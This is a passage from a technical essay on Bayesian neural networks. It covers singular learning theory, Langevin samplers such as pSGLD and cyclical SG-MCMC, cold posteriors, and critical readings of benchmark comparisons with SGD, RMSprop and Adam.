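| Single posterior draw | $0$ | $+k$ | $\lambda-\nu$ | $\lambda+\nu$ |
| Posterior average | $-k/2$ | $+k/2$ | $\lambda-2\nu$ | $\lambda$ |

With $k=10{,}000$ and $n=50{,}000$, the test loss is 0.1 above the best possible for the optimum and 0.2 above it for a single posterior draw. The gap between training and test loss is 0.2 for both, so judging overfitting by the gap would rate them equal, even though the draw predicts worse.

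The posterior average only matches the fitted model to first order, as Fushiki found for correct models. In the earlier example of a Gaussian with unknown mean, variance 1 and 100 observations, the loss exceeds the best possible value by 0.005000 for the fitted model and 0.004975 for the posterior average. The posterior average is better, but its advantage shrinks like $1/n^2$. Any first-order gain from posterior averaging must therefore come from a model that is wrong or not regular.

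### Singular models and the learning coefficient

Neural networks are singular, meaning that they are not regular. Besides the swaps of hidden units mentioned earlier, a unit whose outgoing weights are zero can have any incoming weights without changing the function. The loss can be flat along curves and surfaces that may cross or have sharp corners, and no quadratic describes the loss near these crossings and corners.

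In a singular model, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ takes the place of $k/2$. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) explains it through the volume of the weights near a minimum whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at that minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, apart from possible logarithmic factors. For the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$, $\lambda=1$, so making $\epsilon$ 10,000 times smaller makes the volume 10,000 times smaller. For $w_1^2w_2^4$, $\lambda=1/4$, and the same change makes the volume only ten times smaller.

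When the network can represent the true function, $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$ and can be far below it. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, estimated $\lambda$ for a network with five hidden units and 21 weights. Their estimates ranged from 0.52 to 0.56, rising slightly as the true function became more complicated. A regular model with 21 parameters would have $\lambda = 10.5$.

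Watanabe proves that the posterior average at $T=1$ has an expected test loss of $L_0+\lambda/n$, to first order. The gap between training and test loss is $2\nu/n$, both for a single draw and for the average, where $\nu$ measures how much the log-likelihood of individual examples varies between draws. In a regular model $\lambda=\nu=k/2$, which gives the simpler columns of the table.

The corresponding constant for the optimum, $C$, is the expected maximum of a random process over the set of true parameters. Murfet and colleagues state that $C$ is generally larger than $\lambda$, and *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (Wei and Lau, 2023) adds that it can be much larger. The posterior average then beats the optimum by $(C-\lambda)/n$, a first-order gain.

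A small example shows how posterior sampling can give lower test loss than optimisation despite higher training loss. Let a model predict $y$ as $a\,\phi_j(x)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where training on $n$ examples chooses both the size $a$ and one of 1,000 uncorrelated features $\phi_j$, scaled to unit variance. Suppose that in truth $a=0$, so no feature matters. The optimiser picks the feature that best fits the noise, and its expected test loss is about $6/n$ above the best possible. The posterior spreads its probability over many features, whose spurious effects mostly cancel when the predictions are averaged, so the expected test loss of the average is only $0.5/n$ above the best possible. For a single posterior draw the excess is about $3/n$, which is still lower than the optimum's, even though the draw has higher training loss.

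The result depends on whether any feature has a real effect and on the number of features. If one feature has a real effect and $n$ is large, all three methods find it and the excess test loss is the same as in the regular case, $0.5/n$ for the optimum and the average and $1/n$ for a draw. With $a=0$ and only two features, a draw has a smaller gap between training and test loss than the optimum ($1.35/n$ against $1.64/n$) but still predicts worse, with an excess test loss of $1.18/n$ against $0.82/n$. A small gap is therefore no evidence of better prediction, and a single draw can do better or worse than the optimum.

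### How far these results reach

Watanabe checked the theory on a linear network with six inputs, six outputs and one hidden layer, using 500 examples from a true function that needed only three hidden units. With six hidden units in the network, the posterior average was 0.0350 above the best possible loss, averaged over 25 datasets. This is close to the 0.034 that the theory predicts from the learning coefficient, and about half the 0.072 expected for a regular model with 72 weights.

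Murfet and colleagues compared posterior averages with MAP estimates in small networks that had the correct architecture for their data. They trained each network by gradient descent, froze the early layers, and sampled the 18 weights of the last two layers with a form of HMC. They then estimated the coefficient of $1/n$ in the test loss. With a ReLU between the last two layers, averaging over the posterior instead of using the MAP estimate lowered this coefficient from 5.3 to 3.1 when one hidden layer preceded them, and from 2.0 to 0.8 when five did. Without the ReLU, it fell by only about a tenth. Sampling just the last layer often did better than sampling the last two, which the theory does not predict. Murfet and colleagues suggest that the sampler may have had trouble with the singular posterior of the last two layers.

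The theorems do not apply directly to a ResNet on CIFAR-10. They let $n$ grow while the network stays fixed, but such networks have more weights than training images. The standard results also assume that some setting of the weights gives the true distribution, that the weights lie in a bounded set, and that the loss is an analytic function of them. ReLU networks violate the last condition, although Murfet and colleagues got similar estimates when they replaced ReLU with a smooth substitute. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the conditions as often difficult to check and develops a version for finite $n$.

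Even the regular accounting fails when a network memorises its training set. If the labels are so clean that $L_0$ is 0.02, the training loss at the optimum can't be 0.1 below $L_0$, because a training loss can't be negative. Curvature also vanishes as predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, so few directions near such an optimum may count as fixed by the data.

The $\lambda/n$ result applies to the exact posterior. Wei and Lau show that the test loss of a variational approximation can have a different coefficient, which need not be small even when the approximation fits the posterior closely, as measured by the variational objective. The coefficient for an imperfect sampler is not guaranteed to be $\lambda$ either.

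### Smith and Le's argument for single draws

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, made a stronger claim than the theory supports in general: that a single posterior draw often has a lower test error than the minimum of the training objective. Their reasoning concerns which minimum a draw lands near. The probability of landing in a basin is the integral of the posterior over it. If the basin is quadratic, with its minimum at $\theta_0$ and curvatures $u_i$ of the energy $U$, this is proportional to

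$$e^{-U(\theta_0)}\prod_{i=1}^{d}u_i^{-1/2}.$$

The probability that a posterior draw lands near a minimum is proportional to what Smith and Le call the evidence for that minimum. If two minima are equally deep but one has four times the curvature in ten directions, a draw is $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as likely to land near the broader one. Broad minima need less precise weights, and Smith and Le take this as a sign that such minima generalise better.

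The argument compares basins but leaves out the loss that noise adds within a basin. A draw beats the optimum only if its basin is better by more than this added loss, which is $k/(2n)$ in the regular case. Smith and Le did not test this. They varied the batch size of SGD on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and found that batches of 30 gave higher test accuracy than full batches. They propose that minibatch noise also steers SGD towards broad minima. If so, a sampler has less to gain over SGD than over an optimiser that finds the deepest minimum.

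Murfet and colleagues object to the quadratic approximation, which Smith and Le acknowledged was a problem. In a flat direction, $u_i$ is zero or depends only on the prior, so the product no longer measures the basin's volume. Using the learning coefficient $\lambda$ avoids this problem. For large $n$, the negative log probability of a basin is about $n\hat L(\theta_0)+\lambda\log n$, plus smaller terms. With 50,000 examples, a basin whose $\lambda$ is lower by 100 can therefore have a training loss about 0.02 higher and be equally probable.

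When Lau and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SGD, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower estimates of $\lambda$ and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached almost zero training loss. This supports the link between degenerate minima and good prediction, but all the networks were trained with SGD, so it does not test whether a posterior draw predicts better than an optimum.

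Near-exact sampling has not settled the question either. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tracked single HMC draws and averages of draws separately to check that their chains had converged. But their main comparison with SGD used the averages, and averaging alone could explain their advantage. They also suggest that nearly every draw may be badly overconfident while the average is well calibrated. For some test images, the probability of the correct label went from near 1 in one draw to near 0 in the next. Smith and Le's claim remains a plausible hypothesis about some networks, but there is little direct evidence for it.

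### Why accuracy and cross-entropy can move apart

So far "better" has meant a lower log loss. Accuracy can behave differently, especially late in training. With two classes, let $m$ be the network's margin on an example, positive if the prediction is correct. Multiplying all the margins by a positive factor $c$ changes the loss on each example to $\ln(1+e^{-cm})$ but leaves every predicted label the same. Once a network classifies its whole training set correctly, it can keep lowering its training loss just by becoming more confident. On test images it gets wrong, the loss then grows roughly in proportion to $c$.

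Suppose a network classifies 90% of test images correctly, giving the true label a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. Its test cross-entropy is 0.33. After more training, it classifies 91% correctly, but the two probabilities are now 0.999 and 0.001. Accuracy has improved by one percentage point, while cross-entropy has almost doubled to 0.62.

Smith and Le saw test cross-entropy and test accuracy diverge in a network with 800 hidden units. Without weight decay, the test cross-entropy reached a minimum and then rose for both small and full batches, while the test accuracy levelled off. Full-batch training with weight decay gave slightly lower accuracy than small-batch training without it, but also lower test cross-entropy, so which did better depends on the metric.

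A sampler can lower the cross-entropy in two ways while leaving the predicted labels, and hence the accuracy, almost unchanged. Its prior limits the growth of the weights, as weight decay does for an optimiser, and averaging predictions over draws reduces confidence where the draws disagree.

### Reading the curves

Suppose that Adam or RMSprop reaches a training loss of 0.02, a sampler at $T=1$ levels off at 0.12, and their test accuracies are about equal. A correct sampler of a posterior with 10,000 well-determined directions and 50,000 examples would produce the same difference in training loss, so the higher loss is not evidence that the sampler has failed. The sampler's training and test results are closer together because it fits the training data less well, so the smaller gap does not show that it generalises better.

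The size of the difference in training loss can still help check the sampler. In a quadratic basin, it cannot exceed $dT/(2n)$ for $d$ weights and $n$ training examples, which is 0.2 for 20,000 weights and 50,000 examples at $T=1$. A difference of 0.5 would suggest another cause, such as steps that are too large, an unfinished run, or a sampler and optimiser in different basins. A difference near zero could mean that the data constrain few directions in weight space, or that the noise is too weak or the chain has barely moved from its starting point.

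Lau and colleagues use the same difference to estimate $\lambda$. They start SGLD at a trained network $\theta_0$, add a penalty that keeps it nearby, and compute

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{T}\Bigl(\text{mean training loss of the draws}-\hat L(\theta_0)\Bigr).$$

In the quadratic example this gives $50{,}000\times0.1=5{,}000$, or $k/2$. The method uses $T=\log n$, about 10.8 for 50,000 examples, because in singular models the difference at $T=1$ also contains terms in $C$ and $\nu$. It depends on the chain staying close to $\theta_0$. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports experiments in which SGLD moved the weights well beyond the local region, so it treats the rise in loss as a response to a larger disturbance.

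Such a curve usually shows the performance of the sampler's current weights, so it compares a single draw with an optimised network. To measure the effect of the noise, one can copy the sampler's weights and continue training the copy at $T=0$ with the same objective. The training loss should fall. If the test loss falls by a similar amount, the noise was only harmful, as in the regular case. If the test loss rises, the noise was limiting overfitting. Comparing the copy with a network trained by Adam then separates the effect of the noise from that of the optimiser, which matters because researchers dispute whether adaptive optimisers generalise worse than SGD.

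Knowing that one posterior draw is as accurate as one optimised network also doesn't tell us how much averaging over the posterior would help. In the example with 1,000 features, the average had about a sixth of a single draw's excess test loss, and we could not have inferred this from a draw's training curve.

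## Langevin samplers against RMSprop, Adam and SGD on small benchmarks

Some of the earliest evidence that a Langevin sampler can predict better than an optimiser comes from small image classifiers. *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2016) combined SGLD with the rescaling used in RMSprop. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, the combined method made fewer errors than RMSprop, SGD and plain SGLD. Several later papers build on this method, and one of them repeats its mistake in the temperature.

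### Preconditioned SGLD step by step

Plain SGLD uses one step size for every weight. The curvature of a deep network's loss differs greatly between directions, so a step small enough for the steep ones barely moves the weights along the flat ones, and the chain mixes slowly. Preconditioned SGLD (pSGLD) gives each weight its own step size. One iteration is

$$v_t=\alpha v_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\bar g_t^{\,2},\qquad G_t=\frac{1}{\lambda+\sqrt{v_t}},$$

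$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\frac{\varepsilon_t}{2}\,G_t\,n g_t+\eta_t,\qquad \eta_t\sim N(0,\varepsilon_t G_t).$$

$\bar g_t$ is the minibatch gradient of the training loss alone, while $g_t$ also includes the prior. The first line gives RMSprop's running average of squared gradients and the scaling computed from it, with defaults $\alpha=0.99$ and $\lambda=10^{-5}$. The factor $G_t$ multiplies both the gradient and the variance of the noise, so each weight follows plain SGLD with a step size of $\varepsilon_tG_t$. In slides for the paper, Li and colleagues describe the practical algorithm as RMSprop with Gaussian noise.

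Because $G$ changes as the weights move, the exact algorithm adds a correction of $\tfrac{\varepsilon_t}{2}\,\partial G/\partial\theta$ to each weight's step. If $G$ were constant, the chain would target the posterior without this correction. When $G$ varies and the correction is left out, a one-weight chain with small steps settles to a density proportional to $p(\theta\mid D)/G(\theta)$. $G$ is small where gradients are large, so a region whose gradients are twice as large as elsewhere gets about twice its proper share of the draws.

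Li and colleagues drop the correction to save computation. They prove that this adds an error of at most a constant times $(1-\alpha)^2/\alpha^3$, a factor of about 0.0001 for $\alpha=0.99$. But the proof includes only the newest minibatch's effect on $G$, which is a running average over roughly the last 100 minibatches, or a sixth of a pass through MNIST. If the chain takes longer than that to reach a region with different gradients, $G$ will have adapted by then, and the bias towards regions with large gradients remains. Wenzel and colleagues also warn that a preconditioner that depends on the current weights compromises the sampler's correctness.

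Li and colleagues also ran both samplers on logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers, using 32,561 training examples. Both reached a test error of 14.85%, but pSGLD needed fewer than 4,000 iterations and plain SGLD at least twice as many. Preconditioning should have this effect, since it changes how fast a chain reaches the posterior but not the posterior itself.

### The MNIST results

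The main experiment used networks with two hidden layers of equal width. Li and colleagues trained for 100 epochs in each of their own runs and halved the step size every 20 epochs. After tuning, they used a step size of 0.0005 for pSGLD and RMSprop, and 0.5 for SGLD and SGD. The table gives the test errors.

| Method | 1,200 units per layer | 800 units | 400 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| pSGLD, prior variance 100 | 1.14% | 1.26% | 1.40% |
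| pSGLD, prior variance 1 | 1.24% | 1.32% | 1.45% |
| pSGLD distilled into one network | 1.41% | 1.40% | 1.44% |
| RMSprop | 1.39% | 1.43% | 1.59% |
| SGLD | 1.40% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| SGD | 1.47% | 1.47% | 1.72% |
| RMSspectral | 1.46% | 1.56% | 1.65% |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 2.04% | 1.99% | 1.82% |
| Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior | 1.32% | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| SGD with dropout | 1.36% | 1.33% | 1.51% |

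RMSspectral is another preconditioned optimiser, Bayes by Backprop is a variational method, and dropout switches off random units during training. Li and colleagues took the last three rows from an earlier paper.

A convolutional network trained for 20 epochs had a test error of 0.45% with pSGLD, against 0.65% with RMSprop, 0.71% with SGLD, 0.78% with RMSspectral and 0.82% with SGD. A second convolutional design, trained for 100 epochs, had a test error of 0.56% with pSGLD and 0.81% with SGD.

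In all of these tests, pSGLD beat RMSprop and SGLD beat SGD, the optimisers that share their respective step-size rules. Li and colleagues conclude that accounting for uncertainty in the weights can improve performance. But plain SGLD only tied with RMSprop on the two wider networks, and lost to it on the narrowest network and the convolutional one.

On the convolutional network, SGLD made 71 errors and pSGLD made 45. With the same prior, the two samplers have the same posterior, so if both had sampled it correctly, their averaged predictions would have been nearly the same, as they were for logistic regression. At least one of the chains was probably far from the posterior, so these scores reflect particular training procedures more than Bayesian prediction.

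### Averaging

RMSprop and SGD each predicted with a single network, while the samplers averaged the predictions of many. According to the slides, 30 draws were enough for good estimates. Averaging by itself often lowers the error rate, so the comparison lacks a baseline that averages the predictions of 30 networks trained with RMSprop, or even of 30 sets of weights saved during one RMSprop run.

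The distilled version gives a fairer comparison. Distillation trains one network to imitate the averaged predictions, and that network takes no more compute to run than the RMSprop network. Its error was clearly lower than RMSprop's only at 400 units (1.44% against 1.59%). The two were about level at 800 units (1.40% against 1.43%) and 1,200 units (1.41% against 1.39%), so the sampler's advantage disappeared for the wider networks when a single network made the predictions.

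This doesn't prove that averaging produced the whole advantage, because distillation loses information and here raised the error from 1.24% to 1.41%. A distilled network is also not a posterior draw, so its error is weak evidence of how good the individual draws were. But on this evidence, someone who can run only one wide network has no reason to prefer the sampler.

### The temperature mistake

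Wenzel and colleagues report that an implementation mistake in pSGLD set the temperature to $T=1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.0041 for MNIST's 60,000 training images. The chain therefore sampled a posterior that counts every image about 245 times, and its noise had 6% of the standard deviation needed for $T=1$.

With so little noise, the procedure is close to averaging the weights that RMSprop visits late in training. The MNIST results are therefore evidence for a cold posterior, or for averaging along a training run. They are not evidence for or against the Bayesian posterior, because Li and colleagues did not sample it. As of early 2020, Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at $T=1$.

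The mistake also changes how to read the two prior variances. Li and colleagues attribute the better result with variance 100 to greater uncertainty in the weights. If the mistake tempered the whole posterior, as Wenzel and colleagues' definition of temperature implies, nominal variances of 1 and 100 have the same effect as variances of 0.0041 and 0.41 with only the likelihood tempered. Variance 100 may have done better simply because the prior with variance 1 was too narrow.

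### Are the differences larger than sampling error?

On 10,000 test images, an error of 1.14% is 114 mistakes and 1.39% is 139. Suppose only the optimiser misclassifies $b$ of the images and only the sampler misclassifies $c$. The difference in mistakes is $b-c$, and its standard error would be about $\sqrt{b+c}$ if the two methods were equally good. Shared mistakes cancel, so the more the two methods share, the smaller the standard error. Li and colleagues do not report $b$ and $c$, but one can calculate how many shared mistakes each difference would need to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual 5% threshold.

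| Comparison | Mistakes | Difference | Shared mistakes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pSGLD (variance 100) and RMSprop, 1,200 units | 114 and 139 | 25 | 46 |
| pSGLD (variance 1) and RMSprop, 1,200 units | 124 and 139 | 15 | 103 |
| SGLD and SGD, 1,200 units | 140 and 147 | 7 | 138 |
| pSGLD and RMSprop, convolutional | 45 and 65 | 20 | 3 |

Every network tends to misclassify ambiguous digits, so sharing 46 mistakes out of 114 is quite likely, and sharing three out of 45 is almost certain. Sharing 103 out of 124 is much less likely. The convolutional result and the feedforward result with variance 100 therefore probably exceed sampling error, but it is doubtful that the feedforward result with variance 1 does. SGLD's lead over SGD could easily be due to chance. The distilled network's deficit of two mistakes against RMSprop is negligible.

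This calculation accounts only for variation from the choice of test images. A new random start or a new order of minibatches would also change the counts, but Li and colleagues give a single figure for each method, with no spread over repeated runs. The methods rank in the same order at all three widths, which is mildly reassuring, though all three comparisons use the same test images. Because the sampler was tested with two priors, the larger of its two gains is also harder to trust.

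### Langevin versions of Adam and RMSprop

Later tests added noise to several optimisers and compared each with its noiseless original. Bras and Pagès (2021), in *Convergence of Langevin-Simulated Annealing algorithms with multiplicative noise*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units on MNIST for ten epochs. The best test accuracies were 95.24% for plain SGLD, 96.94% for Langevin RMSprop (L-RMSprop), 97.60% for L-Adam and 97.63% for L-Adadelta (based on another adaptive optimiser). These figures mostly reflect how fast each method learns in ten epochs. The L-RMSprop network misclassified 306 test images, about twice as many as Li and colleagues' RMSprop network, which had 400 units per layer and trained for 100 epochs.

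Bras and Pagès found that adding noise to the optimisers gave no significant gain on shallow networks. With 20 hidden layers, the noisy versions were competitive with the noiseless ones and sometimes better. In another run, they started all the weights at zero, which gradient descent escapes slowly. Adam took some time to escape, while the noise helped L-Adam escape quickly. This benefit comes from getting training started and has nothing to do with averaging over a posterior. Bras and Pagès also shrink the noise towards zero during training, because their aim is to find a minimum.

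*Langevin algorithms for very deep Neural Networks with application to image classification* (Bras, 2022) varied the depth more systematically, using MNIST networks with 3, 20, 30 and 40 hidden layers. Noise did not help with three layers, but it helped with 20, and the gains became significant from 30. At 40 layers the noiseless optimisers could fail because the gradient had almost vanished in the early layers, whereas the noisy versions still trained. Bras also plots the training loss to show that overfitting does not explain the noisy versions' better results. The noise therefore seems to have improved the optimisation, which is different from improving generalisation at a given training loss.

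Bras could not reproduce Li and colleagues' good results for networks with two hidden layers, and cites an earlier paper that noted the same problem. However, Bras describes no averaging over draws, so this did not repeat the original experiment. If the advantage came mainly from averaging, a single noisy network should not show it.

These methods also run cold. Bras adds noise of variance $\sigma^2\gamma P$ to a step of $\gamma P$ times the mean gradient, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $P$ the preconditioner. With $P$ held fixed, the density this targets is proportional to $\exp(-2\hat L/\sigma^2)$. Matching it to $\exp(-n\hat L/T)$ gives

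$$T=\frac{n\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The MNIST runs used $\sigma = 0.0005$, so $T$ was about 0.0075. Bras recommends values of $\sigma$ from 0.00005 to 0.001, which correspond to temperatures from 0.000075 to 0.03. After the first 12 epochs $\sigma$ was zero, so every final network came from an ordinary optimiser.

On a ResNet-20, Bras added noise only to the early layers. The table shows test accuracy without and with this noise.

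| Optimiser | CIFAR-10, without | CIFAR-10, with | CIFAR-100, without | CIFAR-100, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.95% | 77.39% | 45.33% | 45.41% |
| RMSprop | 84.29% | 85.14% | 55.15% | 55.68% |
| Adadelta | 75.23% | 75.74% | 42.28% | 43.84% |

Noise helped in all six cases, but on CIFAR-10 the gains were under one percentage point, while the choice between Adam and RMSprop made a difference of more than seven. A gap that large between two standard optimisers on the same network suggests that at least one was poorly tuned, and better tuning could easily improve results more than the noise did.

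*Langevin algorithms for Markovian Neural Networks and Deep Stochastic control* (Bras and Pagès, 2022) applied the same methods to problems such as setting fishing quotas and hedging financial options. Adding noise sped up Adam and Adadelta substantially, but sped up RMSprop little or not at all. These experiments simulate new random data at every step, so there is no fixed training set to overfit, and the gains can only come from better optimisation.

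Bhardwaj (2019), in *Adaptively Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, adds more noise to weights whose gradients vary more, the opposite of pSGLD. The gradient step itself is not rescaled, so the noise and step no longer match as posterior sampling requires. Bhardwaj trained a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, a deeper convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The method learned about as fast as the adaptive optimisers early on and ended with much better test accuracy. It finished about level with SGD with momentum on the ResNet and slightly ahead on the DenseNet. SGD supplies most of the method's update, so it is the natural baseline, and a near tie with it is only weak evidence that the noise helps.

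Researchers are still designing samplers of this kind, for example in *A Langevin sampling algorithm inspired by the Adam optimizer* (2025).

### Cyclical SG-MCMC

A chain with small steps tends to stay in the region where it starts, so its draws resemble one another. *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by varying the step size in cosine cycles, a schedule that Wenzel and colleagues later adopted. The large steps carry the chain to a new region, and the sampler collects draws there once the steps are small. On an artificial density with 25 peaks, four chains of ordinary SGLD found only four peaks, while four cyclical chains found all 25.

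The main test trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, divided into four cycles with three samples drawn from each. A particularly useful baseline was the Snapshot ensemble, which runs SGD on the same cyclical schedule and saves one network per cycle. The table gives mean test errors over three runs. SGHMC is SGLD with momentum, and the prefix "c" marks the cyclical versions.

| Method | Networks averaged | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
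|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 1 | 5.17% | 22.98% |
| SGHMC | 20 | 4.93% | 22.60% |
| Snapshot, SGD with momentum | 4 | 4.39% | 20.81% |
| cSGLD | 12 | 4.29% | 20.55% |
| cSGHMC | 12 | 4.27% | 20.50% |

cSGHMC has an error on CIFAR-10 0.90 points lower than SGD with momentum. The Snapshot ensemble, which has no added noise, lowers the error by 0.78 points. On CIFAR-100 the reductions are 2.48 points for cSGHMC and 2.17 for the Snapshot ensemble. On both datasets, about seven-eighths of the improvement comes from averaging optimised networks from different cycles. The remaining eighth might come from the noise, or from cSGHMC averaging three times as many networks.

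The ordinary SGHMC row supports the same reading. It averages 20 draws, more than any other method in the table, yet gains little over one network because all its draws come from one region. Zhang and colleagues also found that single draws from the cyclical sampler were worse than those from the ordinary one, although the cyclical sampler's average was better. Its average was better mainly because its networks made different mistakes.

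On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 120 epochs. Averaging nine draws from the cyclical sampler gave a test NLL of 0.888, against 0.894 for the Snapshot ensemble and 0.960 for a single network. The sampler's accuracy was 77.11%, below Snapshot's 77.14%, so its small benefit over Snapshot depends on the metric.

The paper presents the sampling stage as running at $T=1$, but the experiments used a colder posterior. Zhang and colleagues say they took their temperature from Li and colleagues without tuning it, and describe it as a practical technique for fast convergence. Wenzel and colleagues list it as $1/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or 0.0045. They say that a revision added a study of tempering and that the original code tempered the posterior inadvertently, so a setting that began as a programming mistake in one paper was recommended in the next.

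The sampler ran without even this weak noise for most of training. On CIFAR-10 it used plain SGD steps until the last 10 of each cycle's 50 epochs, and on CIFAR-100 it added noise only for the last three. Zhang and colleagues had found that noise early in training hurt convergence, and they also gave the ordinary samplers 150 epochs without noise.

With four separate chains of 200 epochs each, the error on CIFAR-10 fell further, to 3.95% for cSGHMC and 4.09% for ordinary SGHMC. The comparison did not include a deep ensemble of four networks trained independently with SGD, which is the obvious baseline for the same amount of compute.

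## Experiments that sample the posterior as exactly as possible

The samplers in those image tests mostly ran at temperatures far below 1, so their scores are weak evidence about the posterior at $T=1$. Two later groups tried to sample that posterior as accurately as they could, on almost the same networks and datasets, and got opposite results. Wenzel and colleagues found that the posterior average predicted worse than one network trained with SGD, while Izmailov and colleagues found that it predicted better than an ensemble of 50 such networks.

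### The posterior average loses to one SGD network

Wenzel and colleagues' average of 27 ResNet-20 networks sampled at $T=1$ classified 88.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while their single SGD network classified 92.22% correctly. This 4-point gap is too large to be due to chance, since the standard error over three sampling runs was only 0.11 points.

Cooling reversed the ranking. Accuracy and test cross-entropy both improved clearly once $T$ fell below 0.1, and the average still beat the SGD network at $T=0.0001$. At that temperature the sampler is close to a Snapshot ensemble, which averages networks from one SGD run, so the result is weak evidence for a benefit from Bayesian inference.

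The second test used film reviews from IMDB, 20,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. The network was a CNN-LSTM, which combines a convolutional layer with a recurrent layer that reads the text in order. At $T=1$ the posterior average had an accuracy of 82.0% and a cross-entropy of 0.425, again worse than SGD. The best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues report that this average used seven networks, although the sampling schedule they list would produce 18.

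### How fair the SGD baselines were

On CIFAR-10, the SGD baseline's weight decay implied a prior with a variance 200 times smaller than the sampler's, or 100 times smaller if the penalty coefficient multiplies $|\theta|^2/2$ instead of $|\theta|^2$. The SGD settings also came from a published recipe that its developers had tuned for generalisation, whereas the sampler's unit-variance prior was a convention from earlier papers.

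This mismatch probably doesn't explain why the sampler did worse than SGD at $T=1$. Tempering the whole posterior doesn't move the minimum of $U$, so the sampler still had its own weak penalty at $T=0.0001$, yet it outperformed SGD. Wenzel and colleagues also tried narrower priors. Predictions were still best at a temperature well below 1 when the prior variance was 0.01, and they were poor at every temperature when it was 0.001.

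The fairest comparison in the paper comes from runs in which SGD minimised exactly the sampler's $U$. With large training sets, SGD still predicted better than the posterior average. But as Wenzel and colleagues cut the number of CIFAR-10 images, the SGD network's cross-entropy rose sharply while the posterior average degraded slowly. On IMDB, the posterior average deteriorated faster than SGD on both metrics. They call these results inconclusive but suspect that the prior is responsible, because it has most influence when data are scarce.

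The main IMDB comparison did use the same prior on both sides, but the SGD baseline had the advantage of a stopping point chosen on the test set from 50 epochs. With 25,000 test reviews, the standard error of an accuracy near 82% is about 0.24 points, so picking the luckiest epoch can add only a fraction of a point. Most of the benefit would have come from stopping before the network overfitted, which a practitioner could do legitimately by choosing the epoch on separate validation data. But early stopping also means that the posterior average lost to a network well short of minimising $U$, so we can't tell from this result how it would have fared against the MAP estimate.

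### Checks on Wenzel and colleagues' sampler

A bad posterior average could also be the fault of the sampler. Wenzel and colleagues therefore borrowed two measurements from molecular simulation. Correct Langevin dynamics gives the momenta $m$ a known Gaussian distribution, with covariance equal to the preconditioning matrix $M$ at $T=1$. For a group of $d$ weights, the kinetic temperature

$$\hat T_K=\frac{m^\top M^{-1}m}{d}$$

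should then average 1 and fall within a calculable range 99% of the time. The configurational temperature,

$$\hat T_C=\frac{\theta^\top\nabla U(\theta)}{d},$$

checks the weights themselves and should also average 1. In the one-weight Gaussian example with posterior variance $s^2$, it equals $\theta^2/s^2$, which averages 1 only if the draws have the right variance.

The table gives results at $T=1$ with and without the sampler's two refinements, the preconditioner and the cyclical step size. The third column is the share of kinetic temperatures inside their 99% range.

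| Network | Refinements | In range | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | both | 98.9% | 88.2% | 0.358 |
| ResNet-20 | cyclical steps only | 97.7% | 88.5% | 0.350 |
| ResNet-20 | preconditioner only | 90.5% | 88.0% | 0.381 |
| ResNet-20 | neither | 67.6% | 86.9% | 0.507 |
| CNN-LSTM | both | 95.4% | 82.0% | 0.425 |
| CNN-LSTM | cyclical steps only | 76.1% | 51.3% | 0.693 |
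| CNN-LSTM | preconditioner only | 49% | 74.5% | 0.579 |
| CNN-LSTM | neither | 38.4% | 50.0% | 0.698 |

On CIFAR-10 the full sampler did well, except that its configurational temperature averaged 0.94, more than five standard errors below 1. Accuracy hardly depended on simulation quality, so small errors of this kind are unlikely to hide a four-point deficit. I put less weight on the IMDB result.

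There, removing the preconditioner left the network performing no better than chance, and a score that depends so heavily on the sampler's settings could still contain a large error.

Wenzel and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Minibatch noise was not the cause, since temperatures below 1 did best for every batch size from 32 to 256. The small number of draws was not the cause either, since extrapolating to an infinite number lowered the ResNet's cross-entropy at $T=1$ only to 0.341, still worse than at low temperatures. They also trained a ResNet-20 with SGD until it converged, sampled from there for 500 epochs, and then went back to SGD. The network regained the accuracy and cross-entropy of ordinary SGD training, so SGD could still recover from the point that sampling had reached.

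None of these checks would detect a chain that explores one region of the posterior well and misses the rest. The momenta receive fresh noise at every step, so they settle into the right distribution wherever the weights are. The configurational temperature also averages 1 within any region surrounded by very low probability.

The configurational check is even weaker for much of the ResNet. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output using the mean and variance over the minibatch. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by a constant therefore leaves the predictions unchanged, so the likelihood contributes nothing to $\theta^\top\nabla U$ for these weights. The check measures only whether their overall size matches what the prior favours.

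### Full-data HMC beats SGD and a deep ensemble

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC without minibatches, computing each gradient on the whole training set across 512 TPU devices, Google's chips for machine learning. They used 40,960 of the CIFAR-10 training images, 80 per device, and did not augment them with altered copies. Their ResNet-20 used filter response normalisation instead of batch normalisation because it treats each image separately, so each image has its own well-defined likelihood.

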